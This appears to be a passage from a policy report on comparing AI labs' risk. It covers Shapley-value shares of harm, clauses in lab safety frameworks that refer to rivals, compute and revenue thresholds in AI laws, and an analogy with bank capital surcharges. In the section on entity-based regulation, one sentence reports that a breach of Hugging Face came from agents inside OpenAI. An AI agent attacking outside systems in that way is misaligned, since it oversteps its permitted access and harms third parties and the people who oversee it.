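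|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0 | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| 20 million | 20 million | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| 8 million | 32 million | 60 | 360 | 420 |
| 0 | 40 million | 60 | 400 | 460 |

The gain disappears if a fifth of the added users come from the careless lab, because the careful lab's failure rate is a fifth of its rival's. If the rival caused 1.5 harms per million instead of five, two thirds of the added users would have to come from it just to break even. A lab that is only slightly safer than its rivals therefore can't assume that its growth makes the public safer.

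The total number of AI users seems to be growing, rather than a fixed number switching between labs. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app have each gained hundreds of millions of users in little more than a year. Many people use both, so these counts don't show how much use moved from one to the other. New users also benefit, which a count of harms leaves out, so a higher total of harms isn't enough reason to oppose a careful lab's growth.

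The example also assumes that the models stay the same. A growing lab can afford to train stronger ones, and its rivals may hurry to keep up. The fall from 420 failures to 260 would bring no benefit if each failure did 62% more damage. If damage doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, the careful lab's growth would bring no benefit if it brought stronger models forward by two and a half months. The careless lab might also become less careful to win customers back. The total would return to 420 if its failure rate rose from five per million to nine.

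Adding a third lab can greatly speed up the race in Gan's model of labs competing to build AI that surpasses human scientists. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the race takes about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three, each lab's research share rises to 50%, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan's baseline assumes that total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so faster research accounts for the whole increase. The model has every lab put the same share of its computing power into safety, but a newcomer that was much more careful than the others might do less damage, or even some good.

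### Contribution, difference and fair share

People who argue about whether a lab makes the world safer may be talking about three different quantities:

- Risk contributed, the quantity that a weighted score estimates, is 60 harms for the careful lab after its growth.
- The difference a lab makes is the total harm with the lab minus the total without it. If all 60 million of the careful lab's users would otherwise use the careless lab, the total without it would be 500, and the difference is −240. If they would use no AI at all, the difference is +60.
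- A fair share divides the total among the labs, taking account of how each affects the harm that the others cause.

Differences can't serve as shares of the harm because they don't add up to the total. If the careless lab disappeared and its users switched to the careful one, total harm would fall from 260 to 100, so the careless lab makes a difference of +160. Adding the careful lab's −240 gives −80, but the two labs together cause 260 harms.

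The usual way to calculate a fair share is the Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves together. Imagine that the labs enter an empty market one at a time. Each lab's share is the amount by which its arrival changes the total, averaged over every possible order of arrival. Suppose again that the first lab serves all 100 million people until the second one arrives:

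| Order of arrival | Change due to careful lab | Change due to careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab first | +100 | +160 |
| Careless lab first | −240 | +500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −70 | +330 |

The shares add up to 260. The careful lab's share is negative because the lab prevents more harm by taking users from its rival than it would cause alone.

A lab has to be much safer than its rival to earn a negative share. The next table keeps the careless lab at five harms per million and changes the other lab's failure rate:

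| Other lab's harms per million | Risk contributed | Difference made | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −240 | −70 |
| 3 | 180 | −120 | 90 |
| 4.9 | 294 | −6 | 242 |

At 4.9 harms per million, the lab is almost as dangerous as its rival, though it can truthfully claim that the public would be slightly worse off without it. The Shapley method still assigns it 242 of the 494 harms, so "better us than them" is a weak defence for a lab that is only slightly safer than the worst one.

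Shapley shares are hard to calculate for the real industry. For the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, a rater would have to estimate total harm for 512 combinations of labs, almost none of which have ever existed. The method is more useful for thinking about responsibility than for publishing a score.

The asbestos case that Williams and colleagues describe shows why responsibility can't depend only on the difference each employer makes. Exposure at any two of the five mines was enough to cause the cancer, so each employer could say that its own conduct changed nothing, and by that test nobody would be responsible. Under the Shapley method, the second mine in any order is the one that makes the exposure sufficient. Each mine comes second in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a fifth of the responsibility.

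Some courts abandon the "but-for" test in such cases, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues think an AI company could be especially exposed to liability if it recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor. The company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### How labs use the comparison themselves

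Meta's February 2025 safety framework came close to the mine owners' argument. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition would let two labs with equally dangerous models each conclude that its own was not critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies it.

Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting its security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

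Anthropic's policy has changed more. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader right to lower its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that right, on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk. It still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

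*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the next change, a substantial rewrite of the policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards, but the comparison with rivals now affects much more of the policy. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to the stronger measures on its own.

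Anthropic's reason resembles the growth example. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Some of the Anthropic commitments don't depend on rivals, such as maintaining or improving its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Others apply only once a model can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

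| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No specific commitment to delay, though it would strongly consider pausing |

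Competitive pressure is greatest in the last situation, where the policy leaves the decision to the company's judgement. This may weaken one of the original purposes of such policies. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls developing the idea with METR in 2023, partly to make developers work urgently on reducing risks. A company has less reason to hurry if it can cite a rival's carelessness to excuse delaying its own safeguards.

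The 2026 policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must explain what it knows about their models and safeguards and how that affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Readers could see from these disclosures the company's total risk as well as the smaller added risk it used to justify its decision.

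The marginal risk section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* limits when the company may lower its safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and conclude that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

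OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework in September 2026, when the company classified Astra as its first model with a critical level of cybersecurity capability. But the marginal-risk section may not survive the rewrite that *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. The article also says that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, which suggests how much computing power a rival could save by going without it.

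A lab can remain more protective than its rival and still increase total harm. Suppose the careful lab, with 60 million users, lets its failure rate rise from one per million to four because its rival's is five. It is still the safer lab, but total harm rises from 260 to 440, more than before the lab grew. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule this out if the company estimated the effect correctly.

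Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such estimates reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle this for its own model will find it even harder to do so for a competitor's. Competitors may keep some safeguards confidential, so an outsider can easily underestimate their protections, and commercial pressure encourages companies to conclude that a costly safeguard is unnecessary.

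Safety could gradually decline even if the estimates are accurate. If ten successive decisions each raised the industry's total risk by 5%, every company could call its own addition small, but the total would rise by 63%. Williams and colleagues think this could go unnoticed unless a regulator or another body monitors the total.

One partial remedy is to compare models with the technology available at a fixed date instead of with current rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, assesses how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. One of Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A rival's careless release can't change either baseline, but companies could still cite rivals when they decide which safeguards a dangerous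 model needs.

### Does helping the careful lab make everyone safer?

If a careful lab can reduce total harm by growing, a government or investor might want to help it grow. Jensen and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their model, mostly with two labs, by letting one buy computing power at half price. They found that subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely.

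When the labs disagree about how bad a disaster would be, giving the more cautious lab cheap computing pushes the other to cut corners to stay competitive. The cautious lab may not spend enough extra on safety to compensate. Subsidising the less cautious lab can work better, because a lead reduces its pressure to spend on performance, and the cautious lab won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

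A similar problem arises when one lab is twice as good at turning computing power into performance. Of the options Jensen and colleagues tested, subsidising the more productive lab is best if greater performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve, but giving no subsidy is better if it makes safety much harder. They checked these results by solving the model for many sets of assumed numbers, so the results are not general proofs or measurements of real companies. Still, the results show that the growth example can't simply assume the careless lab's failure rate stays at five.

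Slowing down alone also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, three labs start with half of their computing power in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. One lab then cuts its research share to the level in the first column:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab cuts | Risk if all three cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
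| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

(The last row uses the share that would be best for the three labs jointly.) One lab's restraint achieves only 27% to 30% of the reduction from a common rule, partly because each lab accounts for a third of the accumulated hazard. If one lab's third vanished while its rivals carried on, the chance of catastrophe would still be 60%.

These results only partly support Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. A common rule is far more effective, but one lab's near-total restraint still cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, and its rivals slow down too. Gan also finds that rivals could speed up in response to a small cut, if the commercial prize for winning is small enough compared with what else they would lose in a catastrophe. Because all the labs in the model have the same safety practices, it can't test Anthropic's main worry, that careless developers would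 take over from a careful one.

Gan divides the blame for the race between two causes, much as a Shapley calculation divides harm. Labs race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only a third of the danger its speed creates. The prize's share of the blame depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, while removing it after the other cause closes only 39%. The average is 65%.

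Anthropic and OpenAI both favour action that covers more than one lab. Anthropic writes that third-party oversight of all relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among labs, combined with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

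### Which number for which decision?

A hospital buying an AI service should compare failure rates, because a supplier's other customers don't affect how often the model will fail the hospital's patients. An inspector with limited time should start with the weighted scores. In the growth example, the inspector would visit the careless lab first, even after it has shrunk, because halving its failure rate would prevent 100 harms, compared with 30 at the careful lab.

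Someone deciding whether to found, fund or close a lab needs to estimate the difference it makes, including where its users would go and how its rivals would respond. The table gives each number for the two labs after the careful one has grown to 60% of the market:

| Decision | Number to use | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Harms per million users | 1 | 5 |
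| Directing inspections | Weighted score | 60 | 200 |
| Judging whether a lab should exist, if its users would switch to the other lab | Difference made | −240 | +160 |
| Judging whether a lab should exist, if its users would stop using AI | Difference made | +60 | +200 |
| Dividing responsibility for the total, if users would switch | Shapley share | −70 | +330 |

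## Do regulators already scale duties with capability and size?

Several laws already give more duties to developers of capable or widely used AI, but nearly all of them use thresholds rather than weights. A company just above a threshold has the same duties as the largest company in the world. None of these laws sets a lower permitted failure rate for larger developers. American bank regulators have required something close to that from the largest banks since 2016.

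| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Capability |
| EU AI Act, designation | The European Commission's judgement on seven groups of criteria | The same duties | Both |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Risk assessments, risk reduction, outside audits, data access | Scale |
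| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Reports on new models and incidents; above the revenue line, a published safety framework | Both |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two figures | Safety framework, incident reports | Both |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two figures | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit above the revenue line | Both |

### The European rules

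The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it.

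The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its training used less computing power than the AI Act's threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the types of input and output, test results and autonomy, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes that a model's reach has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it, but it gives no figure for end users.

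Annex XIII comes closest to the formula for risk contributed, because it combines capability and use. But it doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, and the result is still a yes or a no. Release terms also matter a little, since developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, does not base duties on capability. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT had met the 45-million-user threshold for designation and had until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Stanciuc (2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks that include harm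 to minors and to users' mental well-being. User numbers are a sensible trigger for duties to address those harms.

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, though, and the duties apply to its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users in the EU at 159.1 million, three and a half times the threshold, but say these are only part of ChatGPT's user base there. They expect many questions about how far the designation reaches to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service. One such question is whether the duties cover a distressed user who never searches the web.

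### The American state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, scales duties with both training compute and revenue. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A covered developer that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, which a count of customers would not measure.

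Legislators chose the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns, not from an estimate of risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they raised it from $100 million to $500 million for this reason, and dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York overhauled its RAISE Act in 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 that July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same two thresholds in all three states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that New York requires more than $100 million in computing costs, a condition that would rarely matter for a company with that much revenue and a model that large.

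Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but about 0.004% for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. A flat penalty therefore weighs least on the largest companies. The EU AI Act avoids this by allowing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.

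### What a threshold does that a weight does not

Thresholds are easy to apply because a company knows its revenue and can estimate how many operations a model's training will take before it starts. The company and the regulator can therefore tell in advance which duties apply. A weighted score would need estimates of failure rates and severity that companies could dispute for years. Many duties, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, are also hard to impose by degree.

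The cost is that the law treats very different companies alike and similar companies differently. Here are four imaginary labs under the state thresholds, with a simple weight (training operations × revenue) for comparison:

| Lab | Largest training run | Revenue | Duties | Weight relative to lab A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $510 million | Full | 1 |
| B | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | Light | 0.96 |
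| C | 5 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion | Full | 446 |
| D | 9 × 10²⁵ | $50 billion | None | 80 |

Labs A and B are almost identical but have different duties, while A and C have the same ones. Lab D has 80 times A's weight, but the state laws consider a company's revenue only if it crosses the compute line, so D has no duties under them. Under the EU AI Act, D would already be above the compute threshold for the presumption. Even if D's model were much smaller, it could come under the Act if the Commission designated it for its reach.

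A revenue test also lags behind a lab's growth. A lab that earns $400 million in one year and $4 billion in the next wouldn't become a large developer until the year after that. Revenue doesn't include the use of downloaded models either, so Mistral was below the threshold in February 2026 regardless of how many people were running its models elsewhere.

Legislators can soften these problems by attaching a continuous charge to a threshold. The Digital Services Act does this with its supervision fee, which takes account of a designated service's user numbers and can't exceed 0.05% of the company's worldwide net income. Inspections could work the same way, with regulators inspecting every large developer and inspecting the most exposed ones more.

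### Is training compute a good measure of capability?

Legislators set the compute thresholds on the assumption that models need a lot of training to become dangerous. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best evidence so far that this is less true than they supposed. In it, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

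The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The difference therefore doesn't come from leaving out operations that SB 53 would include.

This doesn't exempt Anthropic from the state laws, which cover any developer with at least one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thought Kaplan's statement was consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more compute than that. But SB 53's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A newcomer that used equally efficient methods to train a single frontier-level model might not be covered by the law at all, and then it wouldn't have to produce a report or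 a safety framework.

The gap will probably widen. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that methods developed since then would need only a third as many, which would put an equally capable model right at the 10²⁶ threshold. Another improvement of the same size would put it at a third of the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress.

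A fixed compute threshold can also become too low. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 would be well behind the frontier by then. The law could then cover ordinary models that used a lot of computing power and miss more capable ones that used less.

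Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, as in Europe, would cover many of the models now excluded. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that figure for federal law in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would burden smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models.

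Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison, because the true gap was less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models. The June framework also covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development spending, so it would apply to few start-ups. However, Sacks was attacking a later draft bill, which may be broader.

One alternative to counting operations is to measure what the training achieved. Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves, whether through more computing power or better methods. But pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.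 Labs would also have to measure loss on the same text to compare their results.

Governments can also act on capability directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which created a de facto licensing scheme. Officials could respond to what those models did, whatever their training had cost, but companies couldn't know beforehand what would trigger a restriction.

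Regulators can use compute before a model exists, unlike the results of tests on a finished model. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for testing, if the threshold is low enough to catch efficient models. The test results could then determine the heavier duties. A lab's revenue or number of users can't substitute for these tests, because neither shows whether a new model is dangerous.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

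Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the companies that do the most advanced AI research, identified by something like $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development, and would not make the duties depend on the features of each model. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.)

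They argue partly that compute thresholds go out of date as training methods change, and Kaplan's figures have since borne this out. A company's total spending is less likely to become outdated as a measure. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a frontier lab will probably need a lot of it even if each finished model uses little.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company works, because its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its decisions about what to train next affect all its models. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, since it came from agents inside OpenAI. A law based on spending would also cover a company that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell. Under SB 53, that company would have only the light duties, and only if one of its models crossed the compute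 threshold.

The main objection to scaling duties with company size is that a small company can build a dangerous model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law. Z.ai and MiniMax spend only a small fraction of what Anthropic does on computing, so a spending threshold high enough to exempt start-ups might also exempt some developers of strong open-weight models. Those developers could matter most for misuse by determined attackers.

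Company size is therefore a good basis for duties about governance, security and internal use, where the most can go wrong at the largest labs, but a poor basis for deciding which models to test for their ability to help with biological weapons. A law can use both company size and compute, as the state laws already do. However, those laws use revenue only to add duties for companies whose models have crossed the compute threshold, so high revenue alone can't bring a company under them.

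California may soon change its approach. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. A universal minimum would answer the objection about small companies, but it would also cost them more in proportion to their size. The California Department of Technology is also inviting comments, on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, on the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, so those definitions could change too.

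### The surcharge on the largest banks

The state laws mostly require disclosure. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. An exposure-weighted standard would have to specify how much safer a large lab should be, and bank regulators have already worked out an answer to the same question for large banks.

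Banks fund themselves partly with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. More capital makes failure less likely. When a very large bank fails, it can take other firms down with it, so in 2015 the Federal Reserve adopted a capital surcharge for the eight American banks whose failure would do the most damage. Its white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) sets out the principle, which is that a giant bank should have the same expected impact as a large but less critical reference bank:

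**probability of failure × damage from failure = the same product for the reference bank**

Suppose the reference bank has a 2% chance of failing over some period and its failure would cost the economy $10 billion. The expected cost is $200 million. A bank whose failure would cost ten times as much, $100 billion, must have a tenth of the chance of failing, 0.2%, for the same expected cost.

To turn that probability into an amount of capital, the Federal Reserve looked at the losses of large American banks from 1987 to 2014. Very bad losses were much rarer than moderately bad ones, and the pattern gave a simple rule:

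**extra capital ≈ 2.2 × ln(damage ÷ reference bank's damage)**

The result is in percentage points of the bank's risk-adjusted assets, and ln is the natural logarithm. A bank whose failure would do twice the damage needs about 1.5 points of extra capital, and one whose failure would do ten times the damage needs about 5. The surcharge grows more slowly than the damage because each additional point of capital cuts the chance of failure by the same proportion.

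The 2015 rule scores each bank on its size, its links with other firms, its complexity, its business abroad and its reliance on short-term funding. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the surcharge starts at one percentage point and rises by half a point for every 100 points of score. These are still thresholds, but there are many of them and each step is small, so a bank that narrowly crosses one doesn't face the same surcharge as the largest bank in the country.

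### What standard would a large lab need?

For an AI lab, exposure takes the place of damage from failure. The same principle then gives:

**permitted failure rate = reference lab's failure rate × reference lab's exposure ÷ the lab's exposure**

Suppose a reference lab's agents work 10 million hours a month and cause one serious accident in that time. A lab whose agents work 100 million hours a month would be allowed one accident per 100 million hours. If its models were also capable enough to do three times as much damage per accident, the limit would be one per 300 million hours. Both labs would then cause the same expected harm each month.

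Expressing that standard as a safety grade is harder, because the answer depends on how much risk a grade point represents. Suppose the reference lab has a C, worth 2.0 on the Future of Life Institute's scale. A lab with ten times its exposure would need:

| If one grade point | Score needed (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|
| Removes a fixed amount of risk, reaching zero at an A+ | 4.1 |
| Halves the risk | 5.3, which is impossible |
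| Cuts the risk to a third | 4.1 |
| Cuts the risk to a tenth | 3.0 |

No company in the 2026 index scored above 2.66, so none would pass even under the last assumption. The impossible score in the second row is a good reason for a regulator to write the standard as a failure rate rather than a grade.

### Where the bank analogy breaks

The Federal Reserve had nearly three decades of losses to work from, and AI regulators have nothing comparable for catastrophes. They could collect enough data on common accidents. By a standard statistical rule, a lab needs about 300 million hours without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one in 100 million hours. At 100 million hours a month, that takes three months, provided its models don't change. But if the limit were one catastrophe in a thousand years, the lab would need three thousand years without one, so a regulator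 would have to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement instead.

Capital also protects a bank against almost any kind of loss, whether from bad mortgages or a rogue trader. AI labs have no equivalent safeguard, since a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's files. Each kind of harm would therefore need its own limit and its own evidence.

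Choosing a reference lab would be contentious, because the choice sets how much risk society accepts from every other lab. The Federal Reserve could choose a bank near the boundary of the group it was worried about, and rely on existing capital rules to keep that bank reasonably safe. If the reference lab had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a lab that could do ten times as much damage would meet the standard with a 0.5% chance, which most people would still find alarming. The method also doesn't limit the number of labs, so the total risk could grow as new ones opened.

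Companies may lower their scores without reducing the risk. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found that the largest American banks cut their scores in the fourth quarter, when much of the measurement took place. A regulator could prevent that at AI labs by averaging exposure over the whole year. Open weights would be a harder problem. If the measure covered only a lab's own servers, the lab could lower its exposure by publishing its model for other companies to run. It would then face a looser safety standard even though it had given up control of the model.
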